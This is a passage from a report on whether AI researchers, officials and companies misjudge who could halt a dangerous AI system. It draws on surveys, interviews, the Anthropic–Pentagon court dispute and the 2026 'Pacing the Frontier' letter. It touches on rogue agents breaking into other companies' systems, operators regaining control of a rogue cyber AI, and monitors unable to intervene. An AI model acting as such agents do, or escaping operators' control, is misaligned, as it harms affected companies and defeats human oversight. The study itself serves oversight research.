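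The closest measurement of what people in AI think their peers believe comes from natural-language processing (NLP), the field that produced today's language models. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked researchers whether they agreed with each of 32 statements about their field. Respondents then guessed what percentage of their peers would agree, choosing from five bands (0 to 20 per cent, 20 to 40 and so on). Michael and colleagues treated each guess as the midpoint of its band, averaged the guesses and compared the average with the share who actually agreed.

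The survey ran in May and June 2022 and recruited respondents through mailing lists, Twitter, a conference in Dublin and personal emails to senior researchers. The analysis covers 327 people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5 per cent of those who qualified. Nearly three quarters worked at universities. Some of the respondents' guesses were very inaccurate.

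| Statement | Average guess | Actual agreement | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in NLP | 47% | 17% | +30 |
| NLP researchers should make more use of neighbouring fields | 53% | 82% | −29 |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks (standard tests) | 65% | 88% | −23 |
| Better data and accuracy could solve the main ethical problems | 47% | 25% | +22 |
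| Ethics can conflict with scientific progress | 59% | 74% | −15 |
| Releasing a system that is easy to misuse is unethical | 57% | 59% | −2 |

Some of this may be hedging. People who have no idea what their colleagues think will tend to choose the middle band, which makes any lopsided opinion look misjudged. The guesses in the first two rows are both close to 50 per cent, as they would be if everyone had been unsure. But other errors look like real mistakes about colleagues' opinions, because hedging pulls guesses towards 50 per cent and these went the other way. Half of respondents thought most recent research on explainable models was on the wrong track, yet the average guess was 36 per cent. Half also thought explicit linguistic structure would be necessary to solve some important problems, and the average guess was at least 12 points too low.

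The 5 per cent of respondents who were completely confident in their guesses had the largest average error, 20.9 points, compared with 18.5 for those who were slightly confident.

Respondents were guessing about the whole field, but Michael and colleagues could check the guesses only against the people who replied. If those people were unrepresentative, some guesses may have been better than they look. University researchers, for example, were keener on neighbouring fields than industry researchers were. But even in industry 68 per cent agreed, well above the average guess of 53 per cent, so the mix of respondents does not explain the whole error.

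The results look like pluralistic ignorance. Michael and colleagues suspect that public debate had given a misleading impression because enthusiasts for scaling were heard more often than their numbers justified. None of the statements was about control, and the nearest was that governments should regulate NLP systems. Agreement was 41 per cent, which respondents on average guessed accurately. But someone can agree that governments should regulate these systems while knowing that no regulator yet has the power to enforce regulation.

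The survey predates ChatGPT, and researchers' opinions about scaling have probably changed a lot since. It is still useful because it shows that people who read one another's papers and attend the same conferences can misjudge the share of their peers who hold a view by 20 or 30 percentage points. Nobody appears to have repeated the method with the staff of frontier labs.

### Who wants to slow down

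Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In an earlier survey covered by Tech Brew (2025), about four in ten researchers opposed developing AI as fast as possible and 29 per cent supported it. These results don't establish a trend, because opposing the fastest possible development is a milder position than wanting to slow down, and the two surveys may have reached different kinds of researcher. A repeat survey on support for slowing AI development would therefore be useful.

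Neither result shows whether researchers know how many colleagues agree with them. If most of those who want a slower pace wrongly think they are in a small minority, they may keep quiet, which would reinforce the mistake. The team behind the earlier survey suspected something similar. According to Tech Brew, it wrote that researchers' varied views were "currently drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people".

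People who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable were also more likely to favour fast development. This is more consistent with believing that nobody can stop it than with believing that somebody else can. The influence may also run the other way, with people who favour fast development finding it convenient to call artificial general intelligence inevitable.

A pledge could show what colleagues would do as well as what they think. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes asking researchers at frontier labs to promise to pause their work if enough others promise the same. Signers would risk little until enough people had signed, and publishing the total would correct researchers who had misjudged their colleagues' willingness to pause. The July letter from employees of AI companies, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), already provides a little of this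 information, since 1,171 of them agreed in it that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole frontier. The signers evidently don't believe that somebody else already has those tools, though they could still overestimate someone's power over a single system.

Many AI researchers may not expect a catastrophe. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 of them, in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes, "our survey suggests not". A researcher who sees no great danger has no reason to wonder who could stop it, which is enough to explain their inaction. But the survey covered the whole profession, and frontier lab staff are a small minority of it.

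### What people expect of governments

A few researchers at frontier labs have talked about what governments might do. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited about AI systems that could take over AI research itself (*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). They found seven through a search of published papers, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and other participants' recommendations. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier labs, four had left one, and most of the others were academics.

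The interviews lasted between 40 minutes and an hour. The questions covered how AI might speed up AI research, whether companies would release such systems or keep them for themselves, what the risks were and how to reduce them. One question was about "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if a system crosses them. None was about who could stop a system, but some participants mentioned this.

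Participants in seven interviews suggested that a government might step in if a lab kept a very powerful system to itself. A researcher at a frontier lab predicted, "The US government would intervene and the FBI would raid them". The FBI can search a company if it has a warrant and evidence of a crime, but keeping a powerful model in-house is not a crime, and no federal agency has a general power to halt a dangerous one. Of all the responses recorded in these surveys, this remark comes closest to showing a gap between who people believe can stop AI and who actually can.

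It is still weak evidence. The researcher was predicting what the government would do in an extraordinary situation, perhaps after Congress had passed new laws, and may have been exaggerating for effect. The prediction was also about a lab hoarding a powerful system, which is a different problem from a lab losing control of one.

Other participants had little faith in regulators. In 17 of the 25 interviews, Field and colleagues found a fear that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it, and that regulation would lag behind. One lab researcher said it would be "a nightmare" to verify that companies were respecting red lines, and some participants thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. These counts are approximate, because one person devised the categories and nobody checked them independently, but doubts about regulators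 still seem to have been much more common than confidence in them.

The lab researchers' accounts are also evidence against one form of pluralistic ignorance. All of them said that their colleagues regularly discussed the possibility of AI improving itself, and that managers encouraged these discussions. One was impressed by how openly the company's leaders talked about the dangers. Colleagues who talk this freely should know roughly what the others think, though an employee could easily mistake a leader's concern for a plan to act on it. Academics were more guarded. One PhD student said that people who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and such pressure can hide a widely held opinion.

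Lab staff who answered another survey had even less confidence in governments. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin non-profit that supports people inside AI companies who want to report a danger, ran the survey. It sent a separate link for each frontier company through its contacts, later added a public call for responses, and collected no names. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, described the early results in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Every respondent had little or no confidence that a government would understand their concern or act on it.

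This appears to contradict the claim that lab staff are relying on regulators, but the question was about how officials would handle a report, so the answers could reflect doubts about officials' competence or interest rather than their legal powers. People who answer a whistleblowing organisation's survey are also probably more distrustful than their colleagues, and because the result was unanimous, there may have been few respondents. If they did mean that regulators could not stop a lab, they were largely right at the time, since the European Commission could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August 2026.

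Only one of these surveys asked directly about regaining control of an AI system. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) asked national security practitioners what they believe AI can do. According to the institute's announcement, *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 42 experts completed the cybersecurity part, and 42 experts on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons answered the nuclear questions.

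The survey asked whether operators could regain control of a rogue AI system built for cyber operations. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that 48 per cent said it "depends entirely on implementation", 28 per cent were somewhat confident, and 26 per cent were not confident or thought it might be impossible. The published figures add up to 102. The most common answer is also the most defensible, because a system that runs only on its owner's servers is much easier to switch off than one that has copied itself elsewhere. With 42 respondents, each figure could easily be 15 points out, but the answers show little sign that respondents generally assume someone can always shut such a system down.

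The question covers only the technical means of stopping a system, and "operators" could refer to a lab, a deployer or a military unit. A respondent could be sure that the operators have a working switch without knowing whether anyone is allowed to order its use. Answers to other questions suggest that these experts do not consider existing controls adequate. In the cybersecurity part, 93 per cent favoured mandatory regulation, and 85 per cent wanted oversight in place before systems reach dangerous capabilities. In the nuclear part, 62 per cent placed automation bias under time pressure among their top three risks. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's advice too readily, so these experts doubt that a human supervisor is always a reliable check.

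There seems to be no survey of the officials who enforce the EU's AI Act or California's transparency law, who are a different group from national security practitioners. These enforcement officials may know their own powers well and still overestimate how much the labs can control.

### Staff who don't know where to report

Employees who want to warn someone with the power to act have to know whom to tell. In the AIWI survey, 55 per cent of respondents did not know about the whistleblowing policy their company claimed to have. Koch told The Cognitive Revolution that the vast majority had received no training on whistleblowing, and that some were unsure whether they were allowed to take a concern to the board. More than 90 per cent could not name any organisation that supports whistleblowers. One respondent thought the only option in a serious case was to go straight to a journalist.

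The companies describe fuller arrangements. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), which collects AI companies' answers to a questionnaire on their safety practices, one company listed six places where staff could report a concern, including a board member or committee, the legal department, an independent third party and a public authority. Another listed only its human resources department and a public authority. If staff have never heard of a channel, executives or regulators may still believe because of it that they would learn of any serious danger, as senior NASA officials believed before the *Challenger* launch. That would be a belief gap among the people at the top, who would overestimate how much information reaches them.

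Staff are more likely to make the mistake of underrating their own power. An employee who doesn't know that the board accepts reports cannot use that route to ask for a halt. About half of the respondents also had little confidence in their ability to judge whether something they had seen was dangerous. They may leave the decision to a colleague who seems better qualified, even if they understand correctly what powers each person has.

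Some insiders stay silent out of fear or awkwardness. AIWI's campaign post, *Call on AI companies*, quotes one who knew little about the company's procedures and found it "uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected that a report would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. If people are embarrassed to ask how to report a problem, everyone may assume that their colleagues already know.

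A later questionnaire, which AIWI developed with Coventry University, is open to staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI. It asks what concerns they could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how their companies evaluate concerns and which channels exist. To keep out impostors without collecting names, it includes trivial questions that only an employee of these companies could answer. It does not ask who could halt a system, but a few questions about that would fit with the others.

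### Five questions that would measure the belief gap

People who worry about AI, stay silent or do not know how to report concerns could hold any belief about who can stop a system. A worried researcher may think the government will step in or that nobody can, and a silent one may be quiet out of fear or because they feel reassured. A useful questionnaire would therefore need questions about specific bodies and a specific emergency.

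Suppose the respondents work at a frontier lab and read the following scenario. On Monday morning, an AI agent that the company is testing on its own servers starts breaking into another company's computers. It will cause serious damage by Tuesday morning. The questions could then be:

1. For each body on this list, could it order a halt without anyone else's approval? Could it make the halt take effect? Would it learn by Monday evening that the attack was happening and was serious? Could it act within a few hours of learning this? (Yes, no or don't know to each.)
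2. If each body were able to halt the agent, how likely is it that it would do so?
3. Could you halt the agent yourself without asking anyone, and if so, how?
4. What percentage of your colleagues think that each body could halt the agent in time?
5. If you noticed the attack, what would you do first?

The list might include the chief executive, the board, an external evaluator, the US government and the European Commission. The first question covers the four parts of the power to stop the agent, which are authority, technical means, information and time. The second separates the belief that a body can stop the agent from the belief that it will. The third is meant to identify people who underestimate their own power to stop it.

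Someone has to establish the correct answers before the responses can be scored. Lawyers could determine each body's authority from statutes, contracts and company rules, and engineers could check the technical means. Only a drill would show who learns what, and when. Suppose a drill at this company finds that news of an attack takes two days to reach the chief executive, who could then have the agent shut down within minutes. The external evaluator sees the company's records once a month, takes two weeks to review them and can only make recommendations.

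The belief gap for each part is the percentage of respondents who answer yes, minus 100 if the body really has that part of the power, or minus zero if it doesn't. With invented answers from the company's researchers, the scores might look like this:

| Body and part of the power | Answered yes | Correct answer | Belief gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive: authority | 98% | Yes | −2 |
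| Chief executive: technical means | 95% | Yes | −5 |
| Chief executive: information | 85% | No | +85 |
| Chief executive: time | 90% | Yes | −10 |
| Evaluator: authority | 30% | No | +30 |
| Evaluator: technical means | 10% | No | +10 |
| Evaluator: information | 60% | No | +60 |
| Evaluator: time | 40% | No | +40 |

A body needs all four parts to stop the agent, so it is better to count how many researchers credit it with all four than to average the four gaps. Suppose 75 per cent credit the chief executive with all four, and 6 per cent credit the evaluator with all four. Neither could in fact stop the agent by Tuesday morning, so the researchers' main mistake is about the chief executive, and it comes almost entirely from overestimating how fast news travels inside the company. The average gap is misleading because it is 17 points for the chief executive and 35 for the evaluator, which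 makes the mistake about the evaluator look like the main one.

Guessing could produce a false gap here, just as hedging may have done in the NLP survey. If respondents answered at random, about half would say that a powerless body had any given power. A "don't know" option should reduce guessing, and adding an invented body to the list would show how much remains. If 20 per cent of researchers say that a non-existent Federal Model Safety Board could order a halt, guessing may explain part of a 30-point gap for the evaluator's authority.

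The fourth question uses the NLP survey's method. Suppose the researchers guess, on average, that 40 per cent of their colleagues think the evaluator could halt the agent, when only 6 per cent do. That guess would be 34 points too high. Hardly any of the researchers would trust the evaluator to stop the agent, but they would think many of their colleagues did, and they might take their colleagues' calm as a sign that those colleagues know something they don't.

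The fifth question could show whether the false belief affects what people do. Before answering it, a random half of the respondents would see the correct answers to the first question. Suppose 40 per cent of those who had not seen the answers said they would halt the agent themselves or alert someone above their manager, compared with 55 per cent of those who had. The 15-point difference would be the effect of correcting the belief. If there were no difference, fear, incentives or a sense of futility would be better explanations for holding back. People don't always do what they say they would, so a staged emergency would be a stronger test.

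The survey would need about 340 people, 170 in each half, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of that size. That is slightly more than the NLP survey analysed, and Koch estimates that only a few thousand people work close enough to frontier AI to see its most serious problems. Recruiting 340 of them would be difficult but possible, given that 1,171 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*. A university would probably get franker answers than an employer.

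Some of the correct answers will be disputed. Lawyers disagree about whether the European Commission can act against a model that a company is still testing, so the survey should either score that item under both interpretations or leave it out. The answer key would also need updating as new laws change other bodies' powers.

Executives, regulators and deployers could answer the same questions, with the scenario adapted to their work. There are too few executives for statistics to be much use, so interviews would suit them better. Researchers have already used interviews to study how developers and deployers divide responsibility. If the claim is right, each group will wrongly rely on another. For example, researchers may think regulators have a power that regulators lack, while regulators think the labs have information that the labs lack. If instead every group named the same body, and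 that body passed the drill, their reliance on it would be justified. If every group answered that nobody could stop the agent in time, and the drill confirmed it, their beliefs would be accurate and the remaining problem would be the missing safeguard.

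## How deployers and suppliers pass responsibility along

Most organisations that use a frontier model do not get it directly from the lab. For example, a bank might buy a customer-service agent from a software firm that built it on Anthropic's model, Claude, which the firm rents through a cloud host such as Amazon. The software firm and the bank are both deployers. Their contracts determine what each company can do, but a typical arrangement might look like this.

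| Company | What it can see | What it can change | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | Test results and known weaknesses, but often not the bank's conversations | The next version of the model | The supply of the model to the cloud host |
| Cloud host | How heavily the firm uses the model, but rarely what for | Access settings and some filters | The software firm's account |
| Software firm | Its own instructions to the agent, and error reports | The instructions, the tools and the choice of model | The product, for one customer or all of them |
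| Bank | What the agent does to its customers and accounts | The agent's permissions | The agent's access to the bank's systems |

Each of the four has some way to stop the agent, but the companies that understand the model best know the least about what it is doing at the bank. The lab would also cause the most disruption, because withdrawing the model from the cloud host would cut off many other customers. The bank can stop the agent without affecting anyone else. Under European law, deployers of high-risk systems are expected to suspend them when they see a danger, but the bank's staff may not recognise one.

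*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes the same uneven spread of knowledge and concludes that no single company has complete information. A supplier may keep a weakness confidential for commercial reasons, or may not know about it. Some risks also arise only when the parts are combined. The lab might have trained the model to be agreeable, the software firm might have given it a tool for issuing refunds, and the bank might have told it to reduce complaints. Each choice seems harmless to the people who made it, but together they could produce an agent that refunds anyone who complains. An agent can also bring in other AI systems while it works, adding suppliers that nobody at the bank chose.

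Reed and colleagues want regulators to keep the user primarily responsible but also hold suppliers accountable for the risks they create. Microsoft, a large AI supplier, funded the research, though that conclusion hardly favours it.

Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that AI supply chains grew out of many separate deals without an overall plan, and that this has led to "assumptions of minimal responsibility". They add that these supply chains lack the redundancy and clean separation between parts that make faults easy to isolate and correct. Their analysis relies on datasets and information about companies' products, so it can explain why a company might take a narrow view of its duties, but it can't show what the company's staff believe about anyone else's control.

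### What developers told interviewers

Engineers often treat responsibility for AI as if it could be divided cleanly. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, open-source projects and universities for *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023). Many thought the questions in responsible AI guidelines were beyond their power or outside their job, and they often believed the work belonged to the next or previous person in the chain. Some were probably right about their own power, since an engineer who writes a general-purpose component cannot find out everything customers do with it. But that doesn't mean the next person can deal with the problem.

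Developers in an earlier set of interviews relied on users in this way. For *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019) interviewed six people at five companies in fields including health care, industrial processes and vehicles. Most had taken some precautions, such as removing features that made a system unpredictable, but they left the main responsibility to the user. They expected a doctor, for instance, to judge the system's advice critically.

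Yet the developers also thought users were not technical enough to benefit from knowing how the systems worked. One said workers at a paper plant "don't really know what happens inside the system" and did not need to. Another had not really spoken to users and was unsure whether they would expect the information to be perfect. These developers relied on users to catch errors but saw little reason to give them information that might help.

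That looks like a belief gap, since the developers seem to have overestimated what users could detect. But they may have known that users would struggle and wanted others to take the blame. Six interviews are too few to tell which explanation is right, and they took place several years before ChatGPT.

Software developers who use another company's AI also tend to place responsibility elsewhere. For *I Don't Use AI for Everything* (2024), Pan, Wang and colleagues interviewed 19 software practitioners between April and August 2024 about the security and privacy risks of tools such as ChatGPT. They recruited the participants through professional contacts. Eleven participants thought managing these risks was their company's job, four favoured a specialist team within the company, and three pointed to the AI provider. One participant said they worried less when the company took responsibility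 for the risks.

The companies often did too little to justify this confidence. Pan and colleagues found only one with a written code of conduct that covered AI. Most relied on informal reminders about what staff should not upload, although some larger companies also had training and approval procedures. The providers displayed warnings, but 12 of the developers did not notice them or paid them little attention. One developer thought that after such a warning, any leak of sensitive information was the user's own problem. Providers could thus pass responsibility to users through warnings, users could assume that their employers had taken it on, and employers could pass it back to users through spoken reminders.

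These interviews are about who should manage a risk, and people can have a view on that without having one on who could stop a system. Most of the interviews also predate AI agents. A developer can read code a chatbot suggests before using it, but an agent may act before anyone reads the record of what it did.

### The human reviewer

Everyone else relies on the user, who is often a single employee who has to approve what the AI proposes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require such oversight. He concluded that people mostly cannot provide it, and that the policies create a false sense of security and help agencies and their suppliers avoid accountability.

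Suppose the bank has an employee approve every refund that its agent proposes. With 300 refunds in a seven-hour day, the employee has 84 seconds to read each conversation, check the account and decide. If three of the refunds are wrong, the employee will find nothing wrong in 99 per cent of the checks, and approving without looking will come to seem safe. In the circuit-board experiment, people who had seen a robot do well missed more of its later mistakes. The employee has the authority and the means to refuse a refund, but too little time and information to know which ones to refuse.

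Such a reviewer can still be useful to the supplier as someone to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls this a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator can absorb the blame for an accident and so protect the technology and its makers. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. After ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly by hand with unreliable readings. Elish argues that accounts of the crash focused on the pilots' errors more than on how automation had left them short of practice.

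If anyone overestimates the reviewer's power to stop something, it is more likely to be an outsider than the company that appointed the reviewer, as with a powerless advisory committee. An official might see "human approval" on a form and assume that it works. Sometimes it does, as when an employee approves three large transfers a day and has time to telephone each customer.

### The Pentagon's claims about Claude

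A dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department, called the Department of War in the court papers, tested what a supplier can do to a model after delivering it. The department had used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms since March 2025. It wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not drop the bans in its terms on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In early March 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes.

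Emil Michael, the official who wrote the department's risk assessment, told the court on 17 March that it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation.

Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic also could not see the department's prompts. To change anything, it had to train a replacement, which the department and outside cloud providers would test before using it. The government offered no evidence against this account.

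The government soon abandoned the claim. At a hearing in March, its lawyer did not dispute that Anthropic was unable to alter an installed model, as S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon* reports. The government also conceded that it had no evidence Anthropic could update Claude on the department's systems without permission, though it said an audit was under way. Michael's next statement, dated 24 March, discussed only the risk from future updates.

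If Michael believed the first statement, this was a clear belief gap, because the customer thought its supplier had technical means that the supplier lacked. The mistake would have been easy to make. The public version of Claude has safeguards that can detect and stop harmful activity as it happens, according to the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. An official might assume that the military version did too. Michael also recalled Anthropic saying during the negotiations that the department would have to call for permission in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. That could sound like control over operations, but it concerned only what the contract allowed.

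Judge Rita Lin, who decided the case in August, doubted that the fear of sabotage was genuine. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The filings therefore show that a customer made a false claim about its supplier's control, but it is doubtful that the officials who made the claim believed it.

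The government later made a more substantial argument. At a hearing on 30 July, covered in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026), its lawyer said that Anthropic could build undisclosed restrictions into a future model. The lawyer argued that the department could take a rifle apart to check it but could not inspect an AI model in the same way.

Labs do influence their customers through what their models refuse to do. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with its partners to correct the problem. But a lab has to choose in advance what it trains a model to refuse, so this training does not let it halt an operation that it learns about later. Lin also pointed out that many other defence suppliers could tamper with an update if they wanted to.

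An appeals court in Washington reached a different result on the second statute, upholding the designation on 25 September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority held that balancing the risks of new technology was part of the defence secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At a hearing in May, the two judges who later formed that majority had suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier were reason enough for the designation (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). That reasoning does not depend on whether Anthropic could shut Claude off.

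The same facts should worry anyone who was relying on Anthropic to prevent misuse. Its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons existed only in a contract. According to Lin's order, Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the department used the model. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not intervene. An Anthropic employee who knew about the limits and the monitor, but not these details, could easily believe that the company would notice a violation and stop it. The court papers do not show whether anyone believed this.

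The government, by contrast, could remove Claude itself. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal staffing, blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The defence department gave its offices 180 days to comply. In late July, after a court had suspended the orders, the department was still winding down its use and expected to finish by the end of September.

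The delay may have been partly due to how much work depended on the model. Hopkins and colleagues point out that software built around one model's peculiarities can be expensive to move to another. The department could presumably have disconnected Claude much faster in an emergency, but that would have interrupted the work its staff were using it for.

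## What executives and officials say about who can stop

Lab chiefs and politicians rarely say in public who could halt a particular AI system. They say much more about who ought to slow AI development as a whole, and in 2026 they mostly named someone else. Lab leaders asked governments for help, the US treasury secretary said that America could not pause because China would not, and state lawmakers told the labs to agree on a slower pace among themselves. These statements resemble the belief gap, in which each party counts on another, except that several of the speakers also said the party they were appealing to lacked the means to act.

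### Calls for regulation in 2023

In March 2023 Elon Musk and others signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing more advanced AI. Sam Altman did not sign, and complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", as Fortune (2023) reported. In May he told a Senate committee that the government should consider licensing the most capable models. Since no such licence existed, Altman presumably did not think regulators could already stop OpenAI.

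Two weeks later Altman signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority". More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). The sentence does not mention who should act, so it is poor evidence of who the signers thought had control.

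Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google that spring and told the New York Times that he took comfort in "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work anyway. The remark fits the belief that nobody can stop AI development alone, though calling it an excuse suggests that he was not fully convinced.

### Who asked whom in 2026

The main statements of 2026 came within about seven weeks of one another.

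| When | Speaker | Who would have to act | What that party said |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | More than 1,100 AI company employees | The US government | The treasury secretary said America can't pause |
| Early September | State lawmakers | The labs, by agreement | Lab chiefs backed a slower pace, but Amodei said some coordination needs government support |
| Early September | Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist | Every lab | Altman told staff that OpenAI might slow down |
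| Early September | Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary | China | China called the labs' proposals a "Cold War tactic" |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | Labs and governments | Three rival lab chiefs agreed, and President Trump refused |
| 14 September | President Trump | The president | – |

### The July letter

Employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July, shortly after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. Society might need the option to gain time, they argued, but each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing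 automated AI development.

The AI workers did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they wanted the option of a pause, with a third party's support, but not a pause itself (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

Reports give different totals for *Pacing the Frontier* because people kept signing it. A copy from the first day lists 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Two days later the total was 1,273, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026), which also mentions signatories from Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Mistral. Willison gives a later figure of 1,324.

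The signatories were a small share of their companies' staff. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, in Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, reproduces a calculation that divided the first evening's signatures by the number of employees on LinkedIn. About 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The last figure is rough because some of the Google signatories work outside DeepMind.

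Some signatories, including Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, have a good deal of power inside their own companies. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that it seemed "prudent to have the ability to slow down deliberately". Anthropic delayed a training run four months later, which shows it has that ability for its own models, so Joseph was presumably thinking of the whole field.

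Signatories' comments on the site mix up being unable to stop with being unwilling to. "We can't do this unless everyone does," wrote Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no individual actor "is willing to stop unilaterally", which is a statement about incentives. Jon Wolverton, a software engineer at Google, wrote that AI "doesn't have an off switch you can just flip". That is true of a model whose weights are public, but too pessimistic about one that runs only on Google's servers. A junior employee who skimmed these comments might conclude that nobody can stop anything and underestimate what their own company could do.

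The signatories also disagreed about who should act first. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation because voluntary commitments were not enough. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing ways to slow down before the government got involved. Neither assumed that someone already had the problem under control.

### What staff learned about their colleagues

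Another reason Schulman gave for signing was that the letter would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Jeff Klingner of Google wrote that coordination becomes possible once people at labs in both China and America see that the others also want to slow down. Both were in effect treating the letter as a way to correct pluralistic ignorance, in which people share a view but wrongly think that the others don't.

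How much staff learned from the letter depends on what they already believed. An Anthropic employee who thought that hardly any colleagues were worried would have learned that more than 500 were. One who had guessed that a third of the company was worried would have learned little, because the 90 per cent who did not sign may have disagreed, not heard of the letter, or agreed and kept quiet.

The letter could also have misled people into thinking that staff across the labs agree. The newsletter thezvi reports that Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was glad to see "consensus across labs". About 4 per cent of staff signed, which is too few to show a consensus, although the newsletter notes that a much larger share of the best-known researchers did.

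Someone could also sign without wanting to slow down now. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic signed but believed that the pace of development was not yet dangerous. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that slowing AI carelessly could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one.

Some employees may also have signed because their employer approved. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But nearly a quarter of the first day's signatories withheld their names, which suggests that some still saw a risk in signing or disliked publicity.

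Mowshowitz wrote that the letter was strong evidence of more support than people had thought, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo became more optimistic that AI development would slow down. If well-informed outsiders like these had underestimated the concern inside the labs, some employees probably had too. But nobody appears to have measured this. Someone could have asked a sample of employees before publication how many colleagues would sign, and afterwards how many they thought agreed with the letter. The 190 or so people who signed after the first day might have been encouraged by the earlier signatures, or might only have heard about the letter late.

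Even a careful measurement of this kind would have covered only opinions about slowing the whole field. Staff could not learn from the letter whom their colleagues would expect to halt a single dangerous system.

### "An Alien Mind" and "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In early September Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published an essay called "An Alien Mind". Axios reported that it argued "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". This is a claim about what labs should do, but Pachocki almost certainly thought OpenAI could slow down, because the company had already paused some of its training that summer.

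Days later, shortly after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in protest, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable. He thought calls for a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones.

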